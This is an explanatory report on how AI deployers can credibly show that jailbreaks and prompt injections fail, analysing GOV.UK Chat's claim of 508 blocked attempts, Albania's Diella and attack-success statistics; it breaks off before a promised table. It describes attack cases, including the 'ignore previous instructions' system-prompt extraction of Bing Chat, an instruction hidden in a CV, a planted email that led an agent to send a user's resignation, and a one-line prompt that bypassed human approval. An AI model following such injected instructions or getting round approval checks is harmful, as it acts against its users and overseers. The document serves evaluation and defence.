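# How deployers can show the public that attempts to manipulate their AI systems fail

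## What does it mean to show that manipulation fails?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting what is likely to come next, one small piece at a time. Public bodies and companies build these models into their own services. For example, the UK government's GOV.UK Chat answers questions about public services, and courts in Brazil use AI tools in their work on cases. The deployer is the organisation that puts such a system to use and is responsible for it. The developer, usually a different organisation, trained the underlying model.

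A manipulation attempt is any input meant to make an AI system act against its deployer's purpose. Deployers increasingly tell the public that such attempts fail, but hardly anyone who hears this claim can inspect the system. What could a deployer show them that would justify believing it?

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

In a jailbreak, the person using the system tries to manipulate it through what they type. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* gives a harmless example. Kevin Liu, a Stanford University student, told Microsoft's Bing Chat to ignore its previous instructions and asked what was at the beginning of the document above. The chatbot revealed the confidential instructions Microsoft had given it.

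A prompt injection is an attempt to manipulate a system through material it reads, such as a document, an email or a web page. Suppose a recruiter uses a language model to score job applications, and one candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to disregard its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If the model complies, the candidate has manipulated the system without using it directly, and the recruiter has typed nothing unusual.

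Many writers use the terms differently. IBM classes Liu's trick as prompt injection. *AI Insights*, UK government guidance from March 2026, also uses "prompt injection" for anything a user types to get unintended responses. It calls injection hidden in files "indirect" and reserves "jailbreaking" for attempts to get past a model's safety constraints. Sorting attempts by where the text comes from suits a deployer better, because the risks differ. A jailbreaker is a user, so the deployer can watch their account and limit their access. An injected instruction comes from a third party, and a system that follows it does so with whatever access the innocent user has.

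### Why the flaw persists

Before a model answers, the deployer's software combines the deployer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's question and any documents it has fetched into one text. The model receives this text as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It then computes a likely next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Developers put markers between the parts and train models to give the deployer's instructions priority. But the markers are also tokens, and a model learns to follow them from examples. It can therefore follow them nearly always and still fail on a phrasing that training didn't cover.

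Telephone networks once had this problem because they carried control signals on the same channel as callers' voices, so a whistle at the right pitch could operate the switch. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes the fix, a signalling system that became standard in the 1980s and sent commands on a separate channel, where callers' whistles could not reach them.

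In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on digital security, warned that language models do not separate instructions from data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, compares prompt injection with an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Engineers can prevent that older attack completely by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. They cannot do the same with a language model, which only predicts the next token. David C thought it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection. He advised organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, to distrust any product whose vendor promises to "stop"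 them, and to consider whether a language model suits the job if they cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

CyberScoop's headline, *UK cyber agency warns LLMs will always be vulnerable to prompt injection*, uses "always" where the NCSC post uses "may never". The difference matters a little because the post's argument is based on how current models work. It does not rule out a later design that solves the problem for language models, as the new signalling system did for telephones.

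In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI took much the same position as the NCSC had two weeks earlier. It compared prompt injection to scams on the web, called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and conceded that firm guarantees are hard to give. Admitting this doesn't win OpenAI customers, but it gives customers less reason to complain later.

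Models became harder to manipulate during 2026, but security specialists continued to report the same underlying flaw. In April the Center for Internet Security, an American nonprofit that sets security standards, repeated in *New CIS Report Warns Prompt Injection Attacks Pose Growing Risk* (2026) that models cannot reliably tell legitimate instructions from malicious ones. In June Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reported that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a body that ranks software weaknesses, had called the flaw an "unresolved problem" within the architecture of generative AI. In September Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model to date on an outside test of prompt injection. The same month OpenAI described its GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks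 than GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither company declared its model immune, so a deployer who tells the public that manipulation is impossible promises more than the developers do.

### Four claims in one sentence

"Attempts to manipulate our system fail" can mean at least four things. They differ in what would prove them wrong.

| Claim | What would refute it | What would leave it standing |
|---|---|---|
| No attack has succeeded | One past success, however trivial, even if nobody noticed it at the time | A new attack that works only in a laboratory copy of the system |
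| No known attack succeeds | An attack already in circulation that works on the current system | A success last year through a weakness that the deployer has since fixed |
| Attacks succeed rarely, at a stated rate | A repeat of the same test with a clearly higher rate | A single success |
| A successful attack cannot do serious harm | A workable route from a manipulated model to serious harm, even if no attacker has yet taken it | Any number of successes with trivial results |

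The claim that no attack has succeeded is about the past, and its reliability depends on the deployer's records. David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output and every use it makes of other software. This is partly because attackers usually have to refine an attack, and their early failures leave traces. A deployer that keeps no such logs, or whose system has only just gone live, can truthfully say that it knows of no successful attack, but this is little evidence that attacks fail.

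A single event can also refute the claim that "no attack has succeeded". For example, in November 2026 the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026) that a well-known jailbreaker, Pliny, had published the full system prompt of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code on the day the company released a new model, Claude Fable 5.2. The text ran to 953,659 characters, about thirty times the length of the version Anthropic had made public. Whether the leak did any damage depends on whether the tool's security relied on keeping the prompt secret. *AI Insights* warns public bodies against defences of that sort. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, the training organisation SANS and Amazon's cloud business AWS do too. They hold that instructions in a prompt are suggestions to the model, and that real control comes from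 refusing every action unless someone has expressly permitted it.

"No known attack succeeds" covers only the attacks listed by a certain date, so its value depends on who compiles the list and how hard they look. Anthropic made a careful version of this claim in September 2026, when it wrote that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. That statement applies only to the most severe class of jailbreak and only to what was known by then.

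OpenAI's automated red-teaming shows how a list of known attacks can be incomplete. Developers and deployers use red teams, which are people or programs that attack a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI built an automated one from a language model that it rewarded for successful attacks. The model could try a draft attack on a simulation of the target, read a full trace of the target's reasoning and actions, and revise the attack before committing to it. It found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red-teaming or in outside reports. In one demonstration, it planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the AI agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. Before the model found that attack, the claim "no known attack succeeds" could have been true even though the system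 was already vulnerable to it.

A stated rate is more informative, provided the reader knows what it measures. The attack success rate is the share of manipulation attempts that achieve a defined goal, either per attempt or within a stated number of attempts. In August 2026 OpenAI published figures for its GPT-5.6 models, which are reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. One model, Sol, failed on about 0.05% of attacks that came directly from a simulated user, or one in 2,000. When the malicious instructions were in material that the model processed, the average rate was 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. Sol's rate was therefore about 75 times higher for the second kind of attack. TechRepublic points out that these are shares of attempts in OpenAI's own test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use.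 The number of successful attacks also depends on how many are attempted. A service that drew 100,000 attempts a year, each with a one-in-2,000 chance of success, should expect about fifty successes.

Of the four claims, only the claim that a successful attack cannot do serious harm can still hold if the other three fail. Whether it holds depends on what the system can do. David C writes that if a model can operate other software, the deployer should consider the worst an attacker could do with direct access to that software. He favours a rule that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. A model reading a stranger's email would then be unable to send money. The Center for Internet Security likewise recommends giving AI tools the least access they need and requiring human approval before they run code or make high-impact changes.

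These limits help only if they work independently of the model. Some AI coding tools needed human approval to carry out major tasks, but researchers got round this requirement with a one-line prompt, according to CyberScoop. An AI system can also cause harm without access to other software. A chatbot that can only talk may wrongly tell someone that they do not qualify for a benefit, and a tool that summarises court filings may leave out the decisive paragraph. A deployer who makes this claim has to say beforehand which harms it counts as serious.

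### What makes evidence credible

Any deployer can publish the sentence "our safeguards block manipulation attempts" at no cost, whether its system is strong or weak. Economists call such messages cheap talk. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that costless messages can inform a listener when speaker and listener want similar things, but inform less as their interests diverge. Every deployer wants the public to think its system is safe, whether or not it is, so the public can learn very little from assurances of safety alone.

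Michael Spence had described a way out in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). An employer cannot see an applicant's ability, but a degree can still reveal it if studying is harder for less able people. The signal works because its cost differs between the two groups. Put in terms of deployers, let *B* be the benefit of being believed, *c*<sub>s</sub> the cost of producing some piece of evidence with a strong system, and *c*<sub>w</sub> the cost with a weak one. The evidence separates the two when

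*c*<sub>s</sub> < *B* < *c*<sub>w</sub>,

since only the deployer with the strong system then finds it worth producing. Expense as such achieves nothing. An audit that costs a fortune and that every client passes shows that the client had a fortune.

Credible evidence, in this sense, is evidence that a deployer with a weak system could not produce as easily as one with a strong system. Probability theory gives the same test a number. The odds that a system is strong, after someone sees the evidence, equal the odds beforehand multiplied by

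P(evidence | strong system) / P(evidence | weak system).

Take a reader who starts at even odds. If nine in ten strong deployers could produce the evidence and nine in ten weak ones could as well, the ratio is one and the reader should not budge. If only one in ten weak deployers could, the odds move to nine to one. (The figures are only for illustration.)

Many popular statistics do badly on this test. A deployer might announce that its system blocked 50,000 manipulation attempts last year, but that total leaves out the attempts that got through. A crude filter that rejects every message containing "ignore previous instructions" might produce the same total, and David C warns against relying on such filters because there are endless ways to rephrase an attack.

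The analogy with Spence's applicants is imperfect because applicants know how able they are, while deployers may not know how strong their systems are. An organisation with a weak system and poor logs can honestly report that it has seen no successful attack. Deployers therefore need to provide evidence that would be hard to produce if their systems were weak, because checking their honesty would not reveal such a weakness.

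The idea that outsiders should be able to check claims about AI entered AI governance largely through *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a 2020 report by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and colleagues. By then, companies had issued many statements of ethical principle, but outsiders had little way to tell whether companies kept to them. The report asked developers to make verifiable claims instead, meaning claims that are specific enough to be false and that outsiders can test against evidence. It proposed mechanisms including third-party audits, red-team exercises, rewards for people who find flaws, incident sharing, and secure hardware. The report focused mainly on AI developers, whereas a deployer's claim is about something different.

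### Who can know what

The developer knows how it trained the model and can study its internal workings. OpenAI counts its access to reasoning traces that it does not disclose to outside users as an advantage over attackers, and it can watch for new manipulation techniques across all its customers. But a developer generally does not know what a particular deployer has built around the model. The deployer wrote the system prompt, chose the documents, connected the other software and set up any guardrails, which are checks outside the main model that screen inputs or outputs and can block them. The deployer is also the one who can find out what happened after the model answered, such as whether a claimant received money or a judge relied on a summary.

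These choices change how a model behaves. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on its own chat service, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved how the model handled harmful requests. A deployer that uses different instructions cannot assume the same result. *AI Insights* adds that tests, guardrails and safeguards rarely transfer in full from one version of a model to the next, or between vendors. A developer's published scores can therefore help a deployer choose between models, but they are rather weak evidence about the service the public uses.

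Members of the public know the least. They can try a few tricks on an open chatbot, but they learn little if those fail, and they cannot test a tool that runs inside a ministry or a court. Some of the people with the most at stake never use the system. For example, a litigant whose opponent planted an instruction to the AI in a filing would see only the ruling. The deployer cannot simply publish everything, because attackers would read it too.

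The public depends on assessors, such as auditors, government testing bodies, academic red teams and journalists, to examine the evidence and report what they find. The public then has to judge the assessor, which is easier if it knows who chose and paid the assessor and what the assessor had access to. Anthropic discloses that it ran most of its evaluations of the 5.1 models in-house and brought in outside evaluators for some, so readers can give the in-house results less weight. An assessor of a deployed service also needs the deployer's logs, settings and list of permissions, because the developer's documents do not contain them.

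## What have public bodies claimed, and what have they published?

In March 2026 the Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the British government's website GOV.UK, published *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). GDS counted 508 attempts to jailbreak the chatbot during two public pilots and wrote that its guardrails had "successfully prevented all these attempts". A week earlier, Baroness Lloyd had made the same claim about the second pilot, without giving a number, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a written answer to a parliamentary question.

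GDS claims that no attack succeeded during a particular period. Whether that is true depends on what it counted as an attempt, what it counted as a success, and how hard it looked for successes.

### What happens to a question

GOV.UK Chat uses guidance that departments have published on GOV.UK to answer questions. GDS described the steps in its October 2025 transparency record for *GOV.UK Chat*. The software first rejects any question containing a pattern that looks like personal data, such as an email address or a card number. A language model sorts the question by type, because a request for advice needs a different reply from a question about tax deadlines. The software then finds relevant passages in a database of roughly 100,000 GOV.UK pages, and the model writes an answer from them.

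GDS describes two guardrails around this process in *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, its public documentation for programmers. The first, JailbreakChecker, sends the user's question to a language model, which returns a pass or a fail. The second checks the finished answer for things GDS wants to keep out, such as personal data, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric. GDS decided to add the second check after a red team attacked an early version. GDS's *Output guardrails* (2024) records that the red team exposed problems the developers did not believe they could solve by rewording the model's instructions.

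Both guardrails are language models, so an attacker can try to manipulate them too, although getting past all three models is harder than getting past one.

A successful jailbreak would gain the attacker little, because the chatbot makes no decisions, takes no actions and cannot see what people have told other government services. An attacker might extract its hidden instructions, or get an offensive reply and post it online as the words of the British government. In *GOV.UK Chat* (2024), a post about jailbreaking, GDS reassured ordinary users that only people who tried to force such replies would see them.

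A prompt injection could reach ordinary users, but the attacker would first have to plant text in a GOV.UK page that the chatbot reads. The 508 attempts were all jailbreaks, so they don't show whether a prompt injection would work. Willison (2024) quotes a written answer in which the science minister, Lord Vallance, told Parliament that the risks of prompt injection "have been assessed" as part of a government-wide framework for generative AI. The public cannot tell from this answer what officials found.

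### Who was attacking, and why would they?

The two pilots differed in size, in their users and in the model behind the chatbot.

| | Web pilot | App pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Start | November 2024 | October 2025 |
| Users | 10,136 | 641 |
| Questions | 23,838 | 2,670 |
| Who could take part | People who followed a link on selected business pages and joined a waiting list | iPhone users testing a trial version of the GOV.UK app |
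| Main model | OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, as announced at launch | Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Jailbreak attempts | No separate figure | No separate figure |

Users asked 26,508 questions, so the 508 attempts were about 1.9% of them if each attempt was a single question. GDS did not specify this, though its documentation for *govuk-chat*, the chatbot's code, distinguishes a question from a conversation, which is a collection of questions and answers. Someone who tried ten phrasings in one conversation might therefore count as ten attempts or as one. At most 4.7% of users tried a jailbreak, and the share was much smaller if a few persistent users made most of the attempts.

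Most of these people had no obvious reason to attack. GDS said in *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024) that it was looking for people who rely on GOV.UK to run a business. Such people mostly come for an answer about VAT or hiring. The app testers also had a reason to behave, because they signed in through One Login, the government's identity service, and GDS told them in its privacy notice for *GOV.UK Chat* that it would store their conversations for 12 months and use some data to investigate malicious use.

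Some users tried anyway, perhaps out of curiosity. GDS has not described how skilled or persistent they were, so most of the attempts may have been casual ones that a fairly weak system might also withstand. An adaptive attacker, who studies each refusal and changes the attack in response, is a much harder test. Even 508 failed attempts by such attackers would not rule out a low rate of success.

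### How would GDS know that an attack had succeeded?

GDS has not said whether it took the number of questions that JailbreakChecker rejected as the number of jailbreak attempts, which would be the easiest way to count them. If it did, a perfect result was almost guaranteed, because the number of attempts and the number blocked would both have come from the checker.

Suppose users made 535 attempts and the checker recognised 95% of them. It would block about 508 and let about 27 through to the main model. The model might refuse some of those, and the check on answers might catch others. But any attempt that fooled all three would be missing from the count of attempts as well as from the count of successes. GDS could then report in good faith that there had been 508 attempts and that its guardrails had prevented every one. (The 95% is only for illustration.)

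The same method could also overcount attempts, because a strict checker flags some innocent questions. GDS's developers were particularly concerned about such false alarms when they designed the check on answers in July 2024. They wrote that failing to stop inappropriate messages would be "acceptable in a closed pilot". This was reasonable for a small trial of a chatbot that couldn't take actions, and GDS strengthened the guardrails before the web pilot began. But the developers had planned for a pilot in which some bad answers might get through, so a reported total of zero is more surprising and the method behind it matters more.

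People reading the conversations could find attacks that the checker had missed. In the web pilot, GDS manually scored 419 conversations and 1,084 pairs of questions and answers, a small part of the 23,838 questions. In the app pilot, it reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions, about half the total, but chose only questions within the chatbot's scope, which would exclude many jailbreak attempts. Both reviews mainly measured the quality of answers.

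GDS may also have searched the rest by machine. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes automated monitoring that flags possible safety problems for people to review. GDS also lists a code repository, *govuk-chat-monitoring*, for identifying "unintended responses". A search of all 26,508 questions with a separate tool, followed by human review, would be much better evidence than the checker's own tally. However, the repository is private, and GDS described neither the method nor the result of any such search when it announced the 508 attempts.

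GDS has also defined a successful jailbreak in more than one way. Its March 2026 post defines a jailbreak as an attempt to trick the system into an inappropriate or harmful response, while the transparency record defines it as any output outside the chatbot's intended use. A user who gets the chatbot to write a poem about passports has succeeded by the second definition, but probably not by the first. GDS presumably used the March definition for the March figure, but it gave no examples of borderline cases and did not say whether a person or a model judged them.

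An independent recount of the app pilot may already be impossible. The four-week test took place in autumn 2025, and under the privacy notice GDS deletes conversations after 12 months. *Pilot Technical Architecture* (2024) described a plan to export data for longer storage, partly as a log of the system's behaviour "in case of any liability issues". An auditor could still check the 508 attempts only if GDS kept the necessary records.

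### Which system did the attacks test?

GDS changed the model between the pilots. The web pilot began on OpenAI's models, and *Use Anthropic SDK for Anthropic models* (2025) records that by July 2025 Claude wrote the chatbot's answers. GDS published one total of attempts for both pilots. If attempts were spread evenly over the questions, about 457 took place in the web pilot and 51 in the app pilot, so nine-tenths of the evidence would come from a version built on OpenAI's models.

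The true split could be quite different, since iPhone testers may have been more or less likely than business owners to try to manipulate the system. GDS could resolve this by publishing a separate figure for each group.

The version now open to the public may differ again. In March 2026 GDS wrote that the latest version ran on Claude models and that it had built the system to allow switching to new models as they appeared. Its user guidance (2025, updated March 2026) identifies the model only as the one used in Anthropic's own chatbot, and Anthropic has offered several. Safeguards may not carry over in full to a new model, so each change makes the pilots weaker evidence about the current service.

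GDS is considering two further changes that matter more. The second guardrail now checks a complete answer before the user sees any of it, and users wait 10.7 seconds on average. GDS may instead show the beginning of an answer while the model is still writing the rest, which it says would require redesigning some guardrails. It is also experimenting with a chatbot that acts for users, and is exploring simple transactions with government and handovers to departments' own AI agents (GDS, 2025). A jailbreak of the pilot chatbot could produce embarrassing text, but a manipulated system that carries out transactions could submit or change something on a user's behalf. The 508 failures would be poor evidence about such a system, even if GDS kept the same model and guardrails.

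### What else has GDS told the public?

GDS has never told the public that jailbreaking GOV.UK Chat is impossible. In November 2024 it wrote that no language model was immune, that its own testers had already produced jailbreaks, and that jailbreaking "remains a possibility". In the March 2026 post it called jailbreaking an ongoing risk, and two months later it wrote that "no LLM application is completely foolproof". These statements are compatible with the claim about the pilots, since a vulnerable system can run for a few weeks without being jailbroken. But the caveats are easily left out. Lloyd told Parliament that the system had prevented all attempts to get round its safeguards, without adding that a future attempt might succeed.

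The most useful evidence probably comes from two tests that GDS has described only briefly. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities and weaknesses, assessed the chatbot's resistance to jailbreaks. So did the testers who ran its IT Health Check, a security examination of government computer systems. According to GDS's summary in the transparency record, both tests "highlighted the overall resilience of the Chat", and both found that nobody could guarantee that every jailbreak would fail.

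GDS did not state how many attacks the testers tried, how long they had, whether they could see the hidden instructions, or whether any attack worked. Readers therefore cannot tell whether "overall resilience" means that the chatbot withstood every attack or that it failed in a few minor ways. AISI has more expertise than most outside testers and did not build the chatbot, so its verdict is worth more than GDS's own would be. But both organisations belong to the same government department, so the assessment is not fully independent.

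Outsiders cannot easily repeat the tests. *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat* (2025) reports that GDS decided to publish the code for the chatbot's logic but keep its prompts and some configuration in a private package of about 80 kilobytes, because testing had shown that access to the prompts would give an attacker "a significant advantage". Researchers can therefore study how the guardrails fit together but cannot run a faithful copy of them. GDS has also documented an evaluation tool, *govuk-chat-evaluation*, which compares the chatbot's actual outputs with expected ones. The documentation explains how to run the tests but includes no results.

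GDS could fill several of these gaps without publishing any prompts. It could explain how it counted attempts, who judged the outcomes and by what criteria, and how the total divides between the two pilots, and an attacker would learn very little from this.

### What has happened since the public release?

GDS made the chatbot available in the GOV.UK app on 26 March 2026, without publicity, and launched it officially on 14 May. In *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), GDS reported that more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions by the official launch. It also said that performance matched that of the recent pilot and that security experts, including AISI, had tested the system before release. It gave no figure for jailbreaks. If 1.9% of questions were jailbreak attempts, as in the pilots, 15,000 questions would have included about 285 attempts.

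The number of potential attackers has also grown. According to *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026), the app had 563,000 registered users in the week after the launch, and all of them could opt in to the chatbot. They are a far larger and less selected group than the 641 volunteer testers. GDS did not update the jailbreak figure in its May post on engineering or in its August publication on the interface, *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026).

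Public release does let outsiders test the chatbot. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, which works on tax problems affecting people on low incomes, did so in the summer. *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), in Tax Adviser, reports that the group found the chatbot useful for pointing people to guidance, but that its accuracy may still be limited. The group examined answers to honest questions, so its findings have no bearing on manipulation, though a chatbot can mislead people even without an attacker.

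### What must British departments disclose?

GDS wrote its transparency record under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a common form on which British public bodies describe the algorithmic tools they use. The government introduced the standard in 2021 and made it compulsory for central departments in 2024. It applies to tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public and to tools that interact directly with the public, such as GOV.UK Chat.

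The standard requires little information about security. In the GOV.UK Chat record, GDS filled in fields for the tool's owner, supplier, purpose, model, data, human review, performance, impact assessments and risks. It covered jailbreaking in one paragraph under risks and mitigations. The form has no field for the number of attacks, the attack success rate or the findings of a security test, so a department can cover security by naming a risk and stating that experts have looked into it.

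Departments may also withhold information on grounds similar to those in freedom of information law, such as national security. This is sensible for a fraud detector, whose targets would study its record, but it also lets departments publish the least about the tools that people have most reason to attack.

Public bodies were slow to comply at first, and had published only 33 records by January 2025, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee. They have since published more, including the one for GOV.UK Chat, but a record can quickly become out of date. GDS published the GOV.UK Chat record on 7 October 2025 for a four-week test with up to 2,000 users, after which it intended to remove access. The record describes that trial rather than the chatbot in the app today.

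### Albania's incorruptible minister

Albania's government made a far bolder claim in September 2025, when Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI system called Diella as a cabinet member responsible for public procurement and promised that public tenders would become completely free of corruption. Rama remained legally responsible, because the president's decree put him in charge of setting up and running the virtual minister.

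Diella had started that January as an assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services, where it helped people obtain official documents. The National Agency for Information Society, which runs the website, had developed it with Microsoft. Its work there was weak evidence that it would resist manipulation in the new job. Someone who wants a certificate has little reason to deceive the assistant, whereas a company bidding for a contract has a lot to gain and could hide a prompt injection in the documents it writes for an AI evaluator to read. Reuters reported at the time that the government had neither explained what human oversight Diella would have nor addressed the risk of manipulation.

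GDS at least made a claim that a single recorded case of successful manipulation could refute, and it published warnings alongside it. Rama promised an outcome for all public procurement, so a single rigged tender would refute his promise, however well Diella resisted manipulation. In December 2025 anti-corruption prosecutors accused the director of the agency that built Diella, and the director's deputy, of rigging tenders, and a court placed both under house arrest. The case did not depend on anyone having manipulated Diella. Officials who write the conditions of a tender, or decide who may bid, can fix the result before an AI system reads any offers.

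## How much does a run of failed attacks prove?

GDS counted 508 jailbreak attempts on GOV.UK Chat and no successes. A system that nobody can jailbreak would produce that record, but so might a system with a small flaw that the attempts missed by chance. Statistics can put an upper limit on how large such a flaw could be, if the attempts were independent and GDS counted all of them. The limit applies to the future only if later attackers resemble the earlier ones.

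### The bound from zero successes

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with the same probability *p*, whatever happened in the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* attempts all fail with probability

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If attempts are independent, the chance that all 508 fail is about 60% when each has a 0.1% chance of succeeding, 0.6% when each has a 1% chance, and roughly one in 200 billion when each has a 5% chance. A clean record therefore practically rules out a 5% success rate but is consistent with a 0.1% rate.

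By convention, statisticians reject any value of *p* that would give the observed record a probability below 5%. The largest value they cannot reject solves (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for large *n* the bound is close to 3/*n*, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. For 508 attempts the bound is 0.59%, or about one success in 170 attempts. GDS would have needed about 6,000 consecutive failures to bring the bound down to 0.05%, the rate that OpenAI reported for direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol.

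"With 95% confidence" here means that if the true rate of successful attacks were 0.59%, a system would get through 508 attempts without a success only one time in twenty. But suppose that twenty departments each ran such a system and each faced 508 attempts. On average, one of them would see no successes, and that department would have the best reason to publish its count. The bound is reliable only if the deployer would also have published a bad result.

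### How small rates add up

The bound applies to a single attempt, but an attacker can usually try again at almost no cost. Repetition helps even if the attacker changes nothing, because models choose their words partly at random and the same text can fail once and succeed later. If attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in *k* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts | 200 attempts |
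|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 22% | 39% | 63% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 87% | 98% |

Even at a success rate of 0.5%, which is below the bound for GOV.UK Chat, someone who tried 200 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. One success is enough for an attacker who only wants a screenshot of an offensive reply.

A deployer can reduce *k* as well as *p*. If the service locks a user out after eight attempts, that user would have less than a 5% chance of success at the bound of 0.59%. Lockouts work better for a service with verified accounts than for an anonymous one, where the same person can come back under another name.

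### Some targets are harder than others

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, contains figures that can test the formula. Anthropic had the model operate a computer through its graphical interface while Shade, an automated attacker made by the security company Gray Swan, supplied prompt injections. Single attempts succeeded 17.8% of the time. Given 200 attempts at each goal, Shade achieved 78.6% of the goals.

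If the attempts were independent and each had a 17.8% chance of success, the chance of failing 200 times in a row would be about one in 10<sup>17</sup>, so Shade should have reached practically every goal. The rates after 200 attempts in this test are all multiples of one-fourteenth, which suggests that there were 14 goals and that Shade reached 11.

The likely explanation is that the goals behind the 17.8% average varied widely in difficulty. If Shade's attempts had succeeded 22.7% of the time on 11 goals and never on the other three, the result would have been 17.8% for single attempts and 78.6% after 200. The real goals were probably less neatly divided. But for any given average, an attacker who keeps trying will achieve fewer goals if their difficulty is unequal, because extra successes on an easy goal don't make up for failures on a hard one.

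Anthropic's other tests with Shade show the same pattern. The table compares the formula with the results for models using extended thinking, in which a model reasons at length before it acts.

| Test | One attempt | 200 attempts, by the formula | 200 attempts, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, with added safeguards | 9.7% | nearly 100% | 57.1% |
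| Opus 4.5, coding | 0.3% | 45% | 10.0% |
| Opus 4.5, coding, with added safeguards | 0.1% | 18% | 7.5% |

Shade could refine its attacks as it went, which should have pushed the observed rates above the formula's predictions. They were below the predictions in all four tests, so the differences between goals must have lowered the rates more than the refinement raised them.

The gap grows with the number of attempts. *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, an article in The Decoder, describes an earlier Gray Swan test of Opus 4.5 in which attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The formula gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. Anthropic and Gray Swan later corrected grading mistakes in this benchmark, so the shape of the curve is more reliable than its exact values.

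A deployer could take some comfort from this, since the formula tends to exaggerate how much repeated attempts achieve. However, an average can hide a weak spot. Suppose that GOV.UK Chat never produced offensive replies but revealed its hidden instructions to one in three people who asked for them. If only two of the 508 attempts had been requests for the instructions, there would have been a 44% chance that all 508 failed. Yet an attacker who wanted the instructions would need only a few tries.

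Repeated attempts by the same person cause a similar problem. If 50 people each tried ten versions of one idea, and each person's ten versions all worked or all failed, GDS would have tested only 50 ideas, and the bound would be 5.8% instead of 0.59%.

Even in careful tests, the bound depends heavily on what is counted. Shade never succeeded against Opus 4.6 in the coding test. The other models' results there are all multiples of one-fortieth, which suggests 40 goals and thus, at 200 attempts per goal, 8,000 attempts for each setting. Counting 8,000 independent attempts gives an upper bound of 0.04% per attempt, while counting 40 goals gives an upper bound of 7.2% on the share of similar goals that Shade could reach within 200 attempts. The second figure is safer for a deployer whose users will think of goals that Anthropic did not test.

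Newer models have done better, though on different tests. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, attackers had no success against an Opus 5 browser agent in 129 scenarios. If the scenarios were independent, the bound is 2.3%. The result holds only with Auto Mode on, which scans incoming material for hidden instructions and blocks dangerous actions, so deployers who use the model without it cannot rely on this result. In a more general Gray Swan test, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. For 200 attempts, the formula would extend the 2.0% to about 24%, which is probably too high for the reasons above.

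A precise percentage can be hard to use if it is unclear what it is a percentage of. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that summarised Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, listed a 0.41% success rate for prompt injection in coding, with 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded, the model resisted all 200 attempts in nearly every scenario. If it is the share of attempts that succeeded, the formula gives a 56% chance of at least one success in 200 attempts.

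### Attempts that nobody counted

All these calculations assume that someone recorded every attempt and judged its outcome separately. If GDS took its total from the guardrail that blocks jailbreaks, it did neither. Let *d* be the share of attempts that a detector catches. A deployer that records *N* attempts has then missed about

*N*(1 − *d*)/*d*.

If a detector that catches 95% of attempts recorded 508, it missed about 27. If all 27 had succeeded, the true success rate would be 5%, more than eight times the bound, but the official count would still show no successes. Some of the 27 would probably fail, because the main model can refuse and GDS also checks the answers.

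*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested how many attacks three publicly available prompt-injection detectors miss in practice: ProtectAI-v2, from the security company Protect AI, and two versions of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2. Each detector scores how likely a text is to be an attack. Biswas set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the harmless prompts in a standard collection, then kept that threshold for other kinds of text, as a deployer does when it installs a detector and doesn't adjust the settings.

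Biswas also tried a general language model, Qwen2.5-7B, as a detector by asking it whether a text contained an attack. Of the four detectors, this is the closest to GOV.UK Chat's JailbreakChecker. The table shows the percentage of attacks that each detector missed.

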